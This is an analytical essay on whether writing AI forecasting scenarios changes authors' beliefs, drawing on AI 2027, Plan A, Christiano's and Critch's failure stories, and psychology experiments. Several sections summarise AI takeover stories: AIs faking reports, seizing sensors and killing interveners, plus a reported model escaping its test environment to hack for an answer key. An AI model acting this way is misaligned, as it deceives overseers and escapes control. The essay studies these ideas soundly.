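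A discovery like this should affect forecasts too. Suppose someone gives a 30% chance of a deal by 2029, assuming that the verification devices will be ready. If she then realises that there is only a 50% chance of anyone building them in time, and that a deal is half as likely without them, her forecast should fall to 0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 15%, or 22.5%. The team has not published its probability of a deal from before or after its discovery.

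### Six faults in a policy

*Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* uses verification as one of several examples of what a concrete story can reveal about a proposal.

| Fault | Example | What the writer runs into |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Applause lights: appeals to values that nobody opposes | Calling for democratic, multinational development of AGI | The proposal may not include anything to do |
| Bad analogies | Retraining workers, as in earlier waves of automation | AGI can also do the jobs they retrain for |
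| Unexamined consequences | Beating China to AGI | The winner has to do something with a one-year lead |
| Optimistic assumptions | An international safety agreement | Countries that wanted to race will look for ways out |
| Inconsistencies | A pause that nobody can verify | Someone has to build the technology first |
| Missing what's important | Making AI companies legally liable for harm | A company with a dangerous AI and a Chinese rival two months behind has more urgent worries |

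Only the verification example comes from the team's own drafting. The others are what the team called oversimplified illustrations of what might happen if supporters of these policies tried to write them out. Most of the faults can be found without a long scenario. The writer Gwern exposed in one paragraph the problem with beating China, by asking what America would do next, and the team thought even a one-page story was better than nothing. The clearest advantage of a long story with dates is in finding inconsistencies, because it puts events in order.

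The AI Futures Project recommends looking for optimistic assumptions by asking whether the world is "in equilibrium", meaning that every actor has already done whatever best serves its interests. One reader objected that this fails for leaders like Donald Trump, whose tariffs and export controls seemed to follow ego or whim. The team had partly allowed for this in a footnote, where they accept that people don't always act in their own interest but ask writers to explain why.

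### Other changes of mind

Kokotajlo's clearest change of mind came from readers. In the published story, America goes straight to a large deal with China. By late July, he wished the team had shown America regulating its own companies first and then asking China to do the same. When the host asked what had changed his mind, he said mostly "feedback from a variety of people".

He thought China would take the talks more seriously if America had already made some sacrifices. He also thought waiting for a deal was dangerous, because his median forecast for when AI research would be fully automated was the end of 2028, before the deal in the story begins. One rule he suggested would make companies use 80% of their computing power to serve customers and only 20% for research and training. He thought they were using perhaps half for research and training. He guessed that the rule would slow AI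 progress by 25% to 50%. It would also slow China, since Chinese companies copy so much from American ones.

He called the new order both a better strategy and more plausible. "More plausible" is a judgement about likelihood, but critics prompted it and he gave no number.

The authors also disagreed with one another. Kokotajlo wanted companies to make all their research public, while some of his colleagues thought ordinary audits would probably be enough. The published plan has full transparency, but he didn't say whether writing the story had persuaded anyone. According to *Additional research for Plan A* (2026), which a member of the team posted the day after the release, many of them had different intuitions about covert projects during the writing. To study these, the team imagined a Chinese project under a hydroelectric plant and calculated how much power and how many smuggled chips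 it would need, and how fast its AI would improve.

A team member later put the chance of a covert project reaching AGI undetected before 2040 at around 10%, and the chance of the deal dissolving or badly degrading by then at more like 50%. The first figure came from a model. Without earlier figures, nobody can tell whether either estimate had changed.

The team had also run about 100 tabletop exercises by July 2026. In roughly ten of them, America and China began already interested in something like Plan A. These games went much better on average, though some still ended in disaster. In one, the two countries limited computing power without making research transparent, and learned little about alignment in several years. A new administration then let the companies race, and misaligned AIs took over. This outcome supports Kokotajlo's side of the argument about transparency, but he didn't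 say the games had changed his view or anyone else's. These games also can't show whether a deal is likely, because both countries were already interested in one at the start.

Despite its length, *AI 2040 Plan A* leaves some questions for its AIs to settle, which let its writers avoid answering them. In a discussion on the Alignment Forum, one of the writers agreed that it might be very hard to make AIs good enough at philosophy to settle these questions, and wished the team had "written (and thought) about this more carefully".

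The team hasn't attributed any change in a probability or a date to writing *Plan A*. Its forecast dates for AI moved several times in 2026, but it attributed those changes to models and new evidence. Kokotajlo also told 80,000 Hours that governance was going better than he had expected a year or two earlier, and alignment a bit worse. He based this on events such as an OpenAI model breaking out of its test environment and hacking the company Hugging Face in search of an answer key.

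### Selective optimism

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, worked part-time as a consultant to the project for about a year, mostly criticising *Plan A* and suggesting improvements. He said the team had addressed some of his criticisms but not others, and he didn't list which. The team asked him to publish the remaining ones at the launch, paid him for the work and didn't review the result, which he called "Selective Optimism".

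Ngo's main complaint was that *Plan A* is an optimistic forecast, something between a prediction and a recommendation. Such a story leaves out both what its authors consider implausible and what they consider undesirable, so readers can't tell why any event is in it. In the story, alignment becomes a science in 2038, people begin to trust AIs in 2039, and they hand over control in 2040. Ngo wanted a far slower handover and couldn't tell whether the authors did too, or whether they thought nothing slower was feasible.

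Kokotajlo largely accepted this. He said the team had noticed the problem before the launch and written a supplement about it, but could have been clearer. He said readers should treat the main recommendations as recommendations and everything else as a prediction of what would follow from them. Some details are still hard to classify under this rule. The story's dividend pays foreigners less than Americans, as he would expect from a real government, but he would prefer equal payments in the long run.

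Ngo had also advised the team to remove every date after the deal, because the pace from then on would depend on things nobody could predict. The team kept them. In *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* (2026), Mowshowitz defended this choice, arguing that a story needs dates and that critics would have mocked one without them. But the dates that exposed the verification problem all come before or at the start of the deal, and Ngo did not object to those. The later dates mean less, since according to Astral Codex Ten, superintelligence comes so soon after the handover only for the sake of the narrative, and people should let the AIs take until 2100 if they need that long to be sure it is safe.

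Ngo's second criticism was that the story treats a race with China as the natural course of events. He expected AI to cause so much political trouble in both countries that their governments would become cautious. Republicans would fear censorship by AI, Democrats would fear the power of technology billionaires, and Chinese leaders would worry about stability. Kokotajlo partly agreed and called the story "too DC-brained", meaning that it accepted Washington's assumption that America can't regulate AI until China does. Ngo may therefore have been one of the people who changed Kokotajlo's mind about starting at home.

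According to Mowshowitz, Larsen replied that people in Washington do think in terms of a race and that the story has to acknowledge this. This is a good way to keep readers, but the authors can't learn whether a premise is true by choosing it because the audience already believes it.

The third criticism concerned takeoff. Ngo thought AI's effects on the world had been underwhelming compared with its test scores, and that anyone predicting a sudden jump in its power should explain why this gap would close. Kokotajlo denied that the team had accepted a fast takeoff uncritically. He pointed out that AI companies' revenue had grown faster than *AI 2027* predicted, and that speeding up AI research is itself an effect on the world.

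### When a policy won't fit into a story

The team argued in 2025 that if people can't write a scenario in which their policy solves the hard problems, "that's a big red flag". Being able to write one proves much less. The team compared such a scenario to a builder's blueprint, which a client should demand but shouldn't treat as enough to award the contract.

The team says that failing to find a plausible path for a policy is a stronger signal than finding one. An example with invented numbers shows when this is right. Suppose half of all proposed policies would work, and a good writer finds a plausible path for 90% of those that would work and 50% of those that wouldn't. If the writer fails, the chance that the policy would work drops from 50% to about 17%. If the writer succeeds, it rises only to about 64%.

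But if the writer is less skilled or dislikes the policy, and so finds a path for only 60% of the policies that would work, failure lowers the chance that the policy would work only to about 44%. A failed scenario is therefore most informative when the writer is skilled and wanted to succeed. The team's failed attempt to write a robust good ending for *AI 2027* met at least the second condition.

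A policy can also fail in one scenario and be useful in another. Legal liability does not stop the crisis in *AI 2027*, but it might matter a great deal in a world where criminals' misuse of AI is the main danger. The team accepted this, and suggested asking how much the most likely scenario has to change before a modest policy makes a difference. This is hard to judge from a single scenario. Brookings' *Rise of the futurists* (2020) warns that planners are more likely to anchor on their first estimate of a risk when they use only one scenario, and the AI Futures Project called anchoring perhaps the biggest risk of writing one.

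The usual remedy is to test a strategy against several plausible futures, as *Scenario planning for AI x-risk* recommends. *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), from the British government's science office, GO-Science, takes a similar approach. It describes five futures and leaves out any action by the British government, so that officials can add a policy and see what it changes.

*Plan A* includes short stories for the rival plans, but the comparison isn't fair. In the stories for Plans B, C and D, negotiations with China fail because America won't let China check American compliance, while Plan A assumes that America will. In comments under the AI Futures Project's announcement, one of the authors said that the shorter stories were less detailed and ended without a definite outcome. The team also acknowledged there that Plan S "might even be better than Plan A".

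### Favourable assumptions

Authors who want a plan to succeed can choose a helpful assumption at every step. Alexander acknowledged that the story makes America wise "by narrative fiat", while other countries have to behave believably, which includes cheating when that benefits them. The story therefore assumes a sensible American government and tests how China might respond to it.

Plot holes are easy to repair in a story where America always chooses well. When the team noticed that the verification technology was missing, they fixed the problem in a few lines by having America start building it earlier. A real government would have to spend billions of dollars preparing for a deal it hadn't yet decided to seek.

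The authors gave something like Plan A a 5% to 20% chance of happening. If the deal then has about a 50% chance of lasting to 2040 in good condition, the chance that it both starts and lasts is between 2.5% and 10%. A plan can still be worth attempting at such odds, as long as it does no harm if it fails halfway.

Kokotajlo thought that a broken deal would leave the world no worse off than no deal. The researcher Tom Davidson doubted it, because the chips built in the meantime would be "dry tinder". In Kokotajlo's example, companies that were a year away from superintelligence in 2029 might be only a month away with the chips of 2033. To address this, the plan lets each side destroy the other's new chips, but by then both economies would depend on those chips, and a government might not dare to destroy them. Kokotajlo admitted that this could happen but still preferred his own version. He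 said he would also be very happy with one that banned new data centres and let AI software improve instead.

Pethokoukis (2026) argued in *Superintelligence soon* that the story's economics are weak and that this casts doubt on the policies built on them. In the story, world output grows by about 85% in a year in the early 2030s and later doubles annually. Slower growth would shrink the dividend, but the case for countries checking each other's data centres hardly depends on it, so this mistake is less damaging than a wrong assumption about the deal itself.

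China's consent matters more, and it was supposed to be one of the realistic parts of Plan A. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that Chinese leaders probably don't take the loss of control over AI very seriously and think that time is on their side. While this is the case, he said, they probably won't want a deal. America also keeps its lead in computing power throughout Plan A. One critic whom Mowshowitz cites thought that China might accept equality but would never accept a deal that made American superiority permanent. For the scenario to work, China's leaders have to change their minds by 2029 about either the danger or their chances of catching up.

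## Scenarios by other authors

Nearly all the evidence so far comes from Kokotajlo, Lifland and people who worked with them, so it matters whether other scenario writers had the same experience. Marius Hobbhahn published "The next decades might be wild" in 2022. Rudolf Laine's "A History of the Future, 2025–2040" and Joshua Clymer's "How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 Years" came out in 2025, and "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis" in 2026. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, wrote two stories before any of these and answered readers' questions about them at length. CFG, the European think tank, published a detailed account of how it wrote its scenarios. Christiano's answers and CFG's account are detailed enough to look for changes of belief and their causes.

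### Christiano's story of 2019

In *What failure looks like* (2019), Christiano wanted to replace the usual picture of AI catastrophe, in which a powerful, malicious AI surprises its creators and quickly overpowers everyone. Its opening outlines two alternatives. In the first, machine learning makes people better at getting whatever they can measure, which slowly leads to disaster because they can't measure everything they care about. In the second, training accidentally produces AIs that try to expand their own influence, which eventually cause a sudden breakdown.

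Carl Shulman objected that the wording led readers to overlook the robot armies. A Vox article had described the first part as a story about human irrelevance rather than extinction, and had taken "influence" to mean persuasion. Christiano agreed that he had failed to communicate the end state and that the first part was misleading about it. He expected a robot takeover perhaps a year after things got out of control. He had concentrated on the earlier period because it was the last chance to prevent the disaster. He wrote that if there is a Dyson sphere in 2050, it isn't clear that anyone cares what happened in 2048. Shulman therefore changed Christiano's mind about how he had told the story but didn't change his forecast.

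In the same discussion, Christiano said that in his median outcome, people would solve alignment well enough to avoid catastrophe. He thought this might explain why he and Shulman imagined such different failures. Someone who expects things to go well finds near misses the most realistic kind of failure, while pessimists imagine total defeat. A mild failure story may therefore come from an author who thinks failure is unlikely.

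Wei Dai listed five other possibilities that the story omitted or played down, including AI propaganda that drives everyone insane and countries that let a single AI run their whole economy. Christiano replied that two of the five would make his story worse without changing its outline, and that the other three were different problems. He had never meant to cover every risk, so he had little reason to revise anything.

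### Christiano's story of 2021

*Another (outer) alignment failure story*, which Christiano posted in April 2021, has a much grimmer ending. People hand over factories, investments and weapons to AIs they can't understand, and judge the AIs by their results. The early failures are easy to fix. When a factory colludes with its auditors, people start auditing the auditors. When drones in a war game let the enemy take a city and fake the messages from it, people start checking with satellites as well. But each fix trains the AIs to make sure nothing ever looks wrong. Eventually the machines take over the sensors and data centres, replace the incoming data with reports that everything is perfect, and stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene.

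Two years earlier, Christiano had said that even if people failed at alignment, they would probably avoid overt failures such as AIs tampering with sensors and killing people, at least for a long time. In the new story he deliberately made alignment harder, society more competent and the outcome worse than he expected, so its ending doesn't show that he had changed his mind. He put the story at perhaps the 10th to 20th percentile on each of these. He also centred it on a three-year path from a "kind of weird" world to the singularity, the short end of the 3 to 30 years he thought this would take.

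Christiano did expect stories to affect his beliefs. He described this one as the latest in a long series of gradually improving stories, and thought it "very plausible" that his views about alignment would change as he thought concretely about them. He said this four months before *What 2026 looks like* came out, and it is close to Kokotajlo's claim about writing. But he was predicting that his beliefs would change, and he gave no example of an earlier story that had changed them.

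Eight months later, on Filan's podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano guessed that failing to align AI makes the future 10% or 20% worse in expectation. The higher figure could mean a 20% chance of losing everything or a 40% chance of losing half. He hadn't given a comparable number with the story, so we can't tell from this estimate whether his views had changed.

The most searching question from readers was why no AI would expose the plan for the final takeover of the sensors, since many AIs have the job of spotting trouble and one could earn a large reward by doing so. Christiano answered that the plan would have to look harmless to people even after someone had pointed out every catch. It might depend on tiny machines or on interactions between computer systems that nobody could follow. He admitted that this was one of the main ways in which the story was more pessimistic than his own view.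 He also said that his assumptions might together rule out the most plausible failures, because if takeoff lasts several years and society is fairly competent, AIs will probably have time to help solve alignment before events become that incomprehensible.

Kokotajlo says a plot hole like this should make a forecaster doubt an outcome. Christiano seems to have attributed it mostly to the unlikely assumptions he had chosen. He had already written in the introduction that the outcome was worse than he expected, so it is hard to tell whether he learned anything new from the question.

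### Critch and the production web

Christiano had written the 2021 story months before he posted it. He was reminded of it by Andrew Critch, an AI researcher who had published several similar stories a week earlier in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. In Critch's main story, companies buy software that does their managers' jobs, and those that don't buy it fall behind. The automated companies increasingly trade with one another, forming a "production web" that no longer needs people. They sell everyone cheap goods, so nobody can show in court that they are doing any harm. By the time people realise that the companies' goals conflict with human survival, they depend on the companies too much to shut them down. The companies gradually use up or destroy farmland, water and oxygen.

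Critch then retold the story with engineers losing their jobs before managers, and again with banks automating themselves instead of being bypassed. Both versions ended the same way as the original. He concluded that the danger comes from competitive pressure, whichever company or AI takes each step, and that making individual AI systems safe wouldn't be enough to remove it.

Varying a story like this is a good way to find out which details matter. But Critch edited parts of the original and kept the ending, so his variants illustrate his claim that the outcome is robust without testing it. To test it, someone else would need to continue each variant without knowing the intended ending.

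Christiano objected that the story already contained the failure Critch wanted to look beyond. He argued that a company whose AI served its shareholders would also automate everything, join the web and produce as efficiently as it could, but would then use the proceeds for the shareholders, who presumably want to stay alive. He asked Critch to describe the decisions such a company's AI chief executive would make as the company stopped benefiting humanity.

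Critch replied that the AI would begin by checking regularly with its board. The checks would slow the company down, so the board would tell it to check less often, while wishing that every other board would stop doing the same. He also objected to treating alignment as something an AI either has or lacks. A system that is 99.99% aligned at each step could end up almost entirely unaligned after a million steps, because 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is almost zero. Christiano answered that an AI that keeps its board happy while drifting from what the board really wants is a central example of the misalignment that alignment research is meant to prevent.

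They disagreed partly about what to call the failure, but also about how much looking after people would put a company at a competitive disadvantage. Christiano thought the disadvantage would be tiny. He imagined an investor who saves 95% of their income in a world where the average is 99%, and estimated that their share of the world's wealth would fall by about half while the economy grew 10,000-fold. If wealth grows in proportion to the share of income saved, the investor's share falls by only about a third, which strengthens his point.

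Critch thought the production web's advantage would come from cooperation. The parts of each company or country devoted to production would share a simple goal, so they might work together better than people with many conflicting values. Christiano asked for an example. An American manufacturer that gave its discoveries to Chinese rivals would lose money, so competition should eliminate companies that cooperated this way. Critch suggested that two monopolies might agree to charge each other less. But ordinary profit-seeking companies can make that deal too, so the example doesn't explain why the production web would win.

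Shulman supported Christiano with a different argument. If governments had honest AI advisers, the advisers would warn American and Chinese leaders that they were about to die along with everyone else. A handful of governments have the power to stop such a process, and Shulman thought they would be motivated enough to use it.

Christiano doesn't seem to have changed his view in response. He and Critch agreed that alignment and cooperation both matter, but Christiano wrote that they probably couldn't settle many of their disagreements and left readers to think them through. When Critch asked about Christiano's own story, Christiano replied that every machine in it was misaligned, and that it wasn't about helpful machines hindered by their interactions. In the talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano agreed with an audience member that people would have a better chance of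 understanding AI systems if there were fewer of them. He considered the number of systems one of many factors that make the danger a little worse, and thought some risk would remain if almost any of them were removed.

Critch reported a change in his own probabilities. He saw at least a 10% chance that two or more cultures would race to give up control of their technology until humanity died out this century, and at most about a 3% chance of a takeover by a single system. Both figures were "down significantly" from about three years earlier, though he didn't give the earlier numbers. He credited the drop to events, namely computer scientists' greater willingness to discuss such harms and government pressure to regulate the industry.

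The clearest change of mind in the discussion came from Rohin Shah, who wrote a newsletter on alignment research. He said conversations with Critch had convinced him that it wasn't very important to decide whether one more researcher would do better to work on alignment or cooperation. This change concerned research priorities, not the likelihood of any scenario.

### CFG's ten endings

CFG worked on its scenarios from August 2024 to April 2025. It began with a long list of factors that might shape the future of AI and reduced the list to nine yes-or-no questions. These included whether AI agents could make AI research as a whole at least three times faster, and whether the leading American developer was less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one.

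Nine such questions have 2⁹, or 512, possible sets of answers. The staff looked at pairs and triplets of answers and discarded combinations that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policy. For example, they ruled out an all-out race between America and China without automated AI research, which eliminated a quarter of the combinations. They grouped the rest into about ten narratives before writing each one out year by year.

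This method covers far more futures than one author writing forward would, but it requires many judgements about plausibility before anyone has written a scene. At that stage, CFG ruled out a race that begins because leaders wrongly believe that automated research is close. Someone working through a race in detail might have noticed that it could begin this way.

CFG considered giving each scenario a probability but decided against it, because it wanted officials to think about every possibility instead of concentrating on the most likely ones. It also left out futures in which powerful open models cause no large-scale misuse, and said this wasn't because they were unlikely. So the choice of scenarios doesn't show what the staff thought would happen.

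CFG initially assumed that a government-backed AI arms race would lead to acute conflict. Outside experts described a possibility it had missed, in which governments prefer cautious moves to fighting and the world stays divided for a long time without open war. CFG then revised its Arms Race scenario to include two endings, one for each possibility. But it didn't say how likely it considered war before or after the feedback.

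CFG updated one ending of its Takeoff scenario to involve more developers in more countries because the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba had released competitive open models. These late revisions didn't receive the structured expert feedback that earlier drafts had.

The published scenarios include numbers, such as initial growth in the largest training run of 2.5 to 3.5 times a year, depending on the scenario. CFG chose these numbers to fit the stories, so a different number in a later draft would mean the story had changed, but not necessarily anyone's forecast.

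CFG's *The future of AI* makes one general judgement about likelihood, that futures without major disruption are unlikely. Its mildest ending, "A bright winter", comes fairly close to such a future. In it, a huge training run in 2027 disappoints its developers, AI shares crash, and by 2029 most people see AI as just another tool. CFG didn't say whether its staff already expected disruption before they wrote the scenarios.

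Even if CFG had clearly reported changed beliefs, its report would have been only partly independent of the AI Futures Project. The think tank studied *What 2026 looks like* as a model and used *AI 2027*'s computing power forecasts as a benchmark. Kokotajlo and Lifland were also among the 20 experts it consulted.

### Why changes go unrecorded

Most authors have no reason to write down a forecast before they start a scenario. Even the AI Futures Project, whose main business is forecasting, has gaps in its record. Unlike many authors, Christiano gave percentiles for the assumptions in his second story, but they measure how unusual the story was rather than how his beliefs had changed.

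A scenario's purpose also affects whether writing it changes its author's forecasts. Christiano meant his first story to correct a stereotype, Critch wanted more researchers to study interacting AI systems, and CFG wanted officials to test policies against several futures. All three could succeed without learning anything about how likely the events were. Critch had already decided what his stories should illustrate, and an author in that position will tend to treat an implausible step as a problem with the draft and rewrite the step. Readers then see only the revised version. Outsiders know that CFG once assumed an arms race would lead to acute conflict only because it published an account of its method.

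Group projects have a further difficulty, because a think tank doesn't have a single set of beliefs. Suppose three staff members think war is likely and three don't. They might all agree to publish a second ending without anyone changing their mind, or all six might change their minds and publish the same two endings. As with the workshops, distinguishing these cases would require individual forecasts from before and after the project.

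People also seldom announce that their beliefs have stayed the same. Suppose 20 authors write scenarios and five change their forecasts as a result. If 60% of those five report the change and only 10% of the other 15 report no change, readers can expect three reports of a change and one or two of no change. About two-thirds of the reports would then describe a change, although only a quarter of the authors changed their forecasts.

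The bias could also go the other way, because an author whose views shift gradually over months of drafting may not notice, or may attribute the shift to something they read in the meantime. Christiano's 2021 story was one of a long series, and he said a wider community of people refining such stories had shaped it. If the series changed his beliefs, he might have found it very hard to tell which story had changed them, or whether it was one of his own.

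## Experiments on how scenarios affect probability judgements

Most of the events that AI scenario writers have forecast haven't happened yet, so even a complete record of the writers' beliefs wouldn't show whether writing had made those beliefs more accurate. Psychologists can study the effects of scenarios more easily, by randomly assigning people to imagine different outcomes and comparing the groups' probabilities. Some have also scored forecasts against what happened.

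### Imagining one outcome

*The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (Carroll, 1978) reports two experiments. In the first, held before the 1976 American presidential election, 97 undergraduates were asked to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined Carter winning thought his victory more likely than did those who imagined Ford winning. In the second, 93 undergraduates imagined a good or a bad season for a college football team that had recently won the championship. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major bowl game, but the effect didn't appear in their predictions of the team's record. In both experiments, some students also had to explain the outcome, which made no further difference.

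Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter (1982) found a similar effect for events in people's own lives. Participants who imagined winning a contest or being arrested for a crime came to believe more strongly that it could happen to them. Homeowners who imagined enjoying cable television were later more likely to subscribe. The cable result is weaker evidence about forecasting, since imagining a product's benefits may make people want it.

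Koehler (1991), in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment*, reviewed studies of this kind and proposed that people imagine or explain an outcome by temporarily assuming it is true and asking how well it accounts for the evidence. In his account, this changes how they see the problem, weigh the evidence and search for information, in ways that favour that outcome over the alternatives. He concluded that any task that makes people treat a hypothesis as true is enough to raise their confidence in it.

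Writing forward is a task of this kind, because the writer treats each finished year as having happened. It is legitimate to ask what would happen in 2027 if the 2026 chapter came true, but the writer may later give an ordinary forecast for 2027 without fully dropping that assumption.

### Explaining a second outcome

In *Multiple Explanation*, Hirt and Markman (1995) tested the remedy of having people explain another outcome as well. In their first experiment, 307 students read about a successful firefighter and an unsuccessful one. Each had given two risky and two cautious answers on a personality test, so the answers showed no connection between risk-taking and success. The students then explained why a connection might or might not exist and estimated the true correlation.

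| What the students explained | Average estimated correlation |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0.32 |
| Why risk-takers make worse fire fighters | −0.17 |
| Why risk-takers make better fire fighters | 0.65 |
| Any two different relationships | 0.26 to 0.33 |

All the students saw the same eight answers, yet their estimates moved in whichever direction the researchers had told them to explain, so they can't all have been learning something true about fire fighters. A second explanation brought the estimates back to where they would have been with no explanation. That didn't make them correct, because the students who explained nothing also saw a connection that wasn't in the data.

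In the third experiment, 115 baseball fans read about the seven teams in one division during the 1993 season. Some then explained how the Montreal Expos might finish first, and most of these fans went on to explain how another team might win.

| What the fans explained | Average probability that the Expos would finish first |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 46% |
| An Expos win | 69% |
| An Expos win, then a Cardinals win | 45% |
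| An Expos win, then a Cubs win | 51% |
| An Expos win, then a win by another team of their choice | 45% |
| An Expos win, then a Marlins win | 64% |

Going from 46% to 69% multiplies the odds by about 2.6, as a fairly strong piece of evidence would. If writing a scenario had the same effect on a forecaster who gave AGI by 2030 a 20% chance, their forecast would rise to about 39%.

Almost everyone expected the Marlins, a new team, to finish last, and explaining how they might win did little to reduce fans' confidence in the Expos. The alternative evidently has to be plausible. When it was, fans also reconsidered teams that the researchers hadn't mentioned, including the Philadelphia Phillies, who were leading the division at the time and eventually won it. Fans who had explained a plausible alternative ranked the Phillies above the Expos, while those who had explained only an Expos win ranked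 the Expos higher. The second explanation therefore moved fans' forecasts closer to the actual result, though only in one division in one season.

The remaining experiment involved 548 students and two imaginary football teams. Surprisingly, explaining a narrow win and then a convincing win by the same team removed the bias about as well as explaining a win by each team. Explaining even two versions of the same outcome may therefore be enough to make people think more widely.

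*AI 2027* has two endings, but writing them probably did little to correct its authors' dates. Both endings branch off after AI has automated coding in 2027, so the team considered different consequences of early AGI, not a later arrival. Larsen also thought the hopeful ending rather unlikely, so, like the Marlins, it may be too implausible an alternative to change a forecast much. A better safeguard would be an equally detailed story by the same authors in which AGI takes until 2040 for ordinary technical reasons.

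Knowing about the bias probably isn't enough to prevent it. Hirt and Markman cite an experiment by Lord, Lepper and Preston, who found that warning people and telling them to be unbiased made no difference, but making them consider the opposite outcome did.

### Experts who imagine many futures

Companies hire scenario consultants partly to reduce overconfidence, on the theory that imagining several futures makes people less sure of any one. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, tested this on political experts and reported the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). The experts imagined various ways Canada might break up and various futures for the Japanese economy. According to Bet On It's *Mind Wide Open*, a summary by the economist Bryan Caplan, their probabilities added up to about 100% before the exercise. Afterwards, the average expert's probabilities for Canada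 added up to 158%.

Probabilities for mutually exclusive outcomes can't add up to more than 100%, so these forecasts were mistaken whatever happened later. Tetlock thought that as the experts explored more specific stories, such as one in which Quebec leaves and Alberta considers joining the United States, they found it harder to keep the other possibilities in mind. Scaling a total of 160% down to 100% would turn a probability of 40% into 25%, but this restores the original forecasts only if the exercise inflated every probability by the same proportion.

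The experts also raised their probabilities for events that didn't happen, which made their forecasts less accurate. This loss of accuracy is weaker evidence than the 158%, because any exercise that makes upheaval seem more likely will reduce accuracy when little changes. If Quebec had left Canada, the same exercise might have made their forecasts more accurate.

Tetlock's best forecasters were generally "foxes", who draw on many ideas, rather than "hedgehogs", who interpret events through one big theory. In the scenario exercises, however, foxes working on their own specialist subject were the worst affected. Hedgehogs avoided the error because they dismissed the strange possibilities. Hirt and Markman, by contrast, found that fans who knew more about baseball were less affected by explaining an Expos win. Perhaps a knowledgeable fan remembers a team's weaknesses, while an expert on Canada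 uses the same sort of knowledge to make each new break-up scenario more convincing. AI scenario writers seem closer to Tetlock's foxes, because they specialise in the subject and imagine unusual futures for a living.

Forecasting a distribution over dates gives some protection, because someone who raises the chance that AGI arrives in 2027 has to lower it for some other year, or for never. Separate probabilities for a treaty, a takeover and a stock market crash aren't constrained this way unless the forecaster also writes down the chance of everything else. A distribution that adds up to 100% can still be centred on the wrong year.

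### Wider ranges

Scenarios might improve a forecast by making it less certain, even if they don't change its midpoint. McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv (2008) report that people's 90% ranges typically contain the true value only about half the time. In their own experiment, information technology professionals were about as overconfident as students. If errors follow a bell curve, a range that contains the true value half the time must be about 2.4 times as wide to contain it 90% of the time. By that standard, a forecaster who is 90% sure AGI will arrive within a particular ten-year period should have chosen a period of about 24 years.

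In 1993 Schoemaker, a management researcher, published experiments in which MBA students forecast figures such as a company's profit margin or market share. They gave wider ranges after using scenarios. He suggested that this happens because one bias offsets another. People tend to judge a detailed combination of events more likely than one of those events alone, a mistake known as the conjunction fallacy. In his account, a vivid story about an extreme outcome therefore makes the outcome seem more plausible, and people widen their overconfident ranges to include it.

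His MBA students had no comparison group, so they may have widened their ranges just because they thought about the question again. Kuhn and Sniezek (1996) included a comparison group and found the opposite. Psychology undergraduates who had used scenarios were more confident than those who had not in their long-range forecasts of matters such as world population and Chicago's murder rate. In *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014) suggest that the results may conflict because only the second study had a comparison group, or because the MBA students knew more about the subjects of their forecasts.

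If writing a scenario has this benefit, the record of AI forecasts would mostly not show it, because a range can double in width while its median stays the same.

Phadnis and colleagues ran their own studies at a state transport department and an ocean port in the United States, where company executives, officials and other experts judged whether to build particular roads, railways and other projects for the next 30 years. The researchers randomly assigned each expert to one scenario. The experts discussed their scenario in groups, judged how useful each project would be in that future, and later heard what the other groups had concluded.

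By the end, 55% of the judgements at the transport department and 70% of those at the port had changed, although average confidence at the port had hardly moved, from 0.811 to 0.814. Experts' recommendations shifted toward projects that looked useful in their assigned scenario and away from those that looked wasteful in it. Since the scenarios were assigned at random, two equally knowledgeable people could have left the first discussion with different recommendations because they had read different scenarios.

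Hearing about the other scenarios gave the experts a chance to correct this. At the transport department, the share of judgements in favour of building fell from 80% before the workshop to 73% after the experts had heard about every scenario. Using scenarios may therefore make people more critical of plans. But the agencies needed advice from everyone, so there was no comparison group without scenarios, and some people change their answer when they are asked the same question twice.

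### Scenario training in a forecasting tournament

The best test of accuracy comes from the Good Judgment Project, a team including Tetlock that competed in a forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. In the year from September 2011, the team randomly assigned 1,593 forecasters to nine groups. A third of the groups received scenario training, a third probability training and a third neither. Each kind of training took about 45 minutes.

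Scenario training taught people to imagine more futures and use decision trees. It also warned them against predicting too much change and against giving mutually exclusive outcomes a total probability above 100%, the error Tetlock's experts had made. Probability training taught people to start from how often similar events had happened, average several estimates, extend trends and avoid common biases.

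The forecasters estimated the chances of events such as Silvio Berlusconi leaving office by the end of 2011. The project scored their estimates using the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors for each possible outcome, so lower scores are better. Someone who gives an event a 90% chance scores 0.1² + 0.1², or 0.02, if it happens and 0.9² + 0.9², or 1.62, if it doesn't.

Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, found that scenario training beat no training and that probability training beat scenario training. They also published scores for different stages of questions that stayed open for at least a month. Averaged across forecasters who worked alone, saw other people's forecasts or worked in teams, the first-year scores were:

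| Time of forecast | No training | Scenario training | Probability training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First week | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| Middle two weeks | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| Last week | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.24 |

Scenario training seems to have helped mainly in the first week, when it improved scores by about 9%. This is roughly the difference between always giving 54% to the outcome that happens and always giving it 56%. The benefit almost disappeared later, while probability training helped throughout. The team kept only probability training for the following year. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) found in *Developing expert political judgment* that less than an hour of training in avoiding biases improved scores by 6% to 11% in each of four years of tournaments.

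These results are moderately encouraging for scenario writers. A forecast about AGI is more like one made in a question's first week than in its last, because the event may be years away and little of the evidence is decisive. Imagining more futures might help most at that early stage. But the forecasters learned to imagine several futures briefly, with explicit warnings about probability, rather than to spend a year on one long story. The questions they answered also stayed open for about three months on average.

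The comparison also suggests that a forecaster with limited time should first learn to extend trends and average estimates. These methods are closer to the AI Futures Project's timelines modeling than to its story writing.

### How far debate moved forecasts

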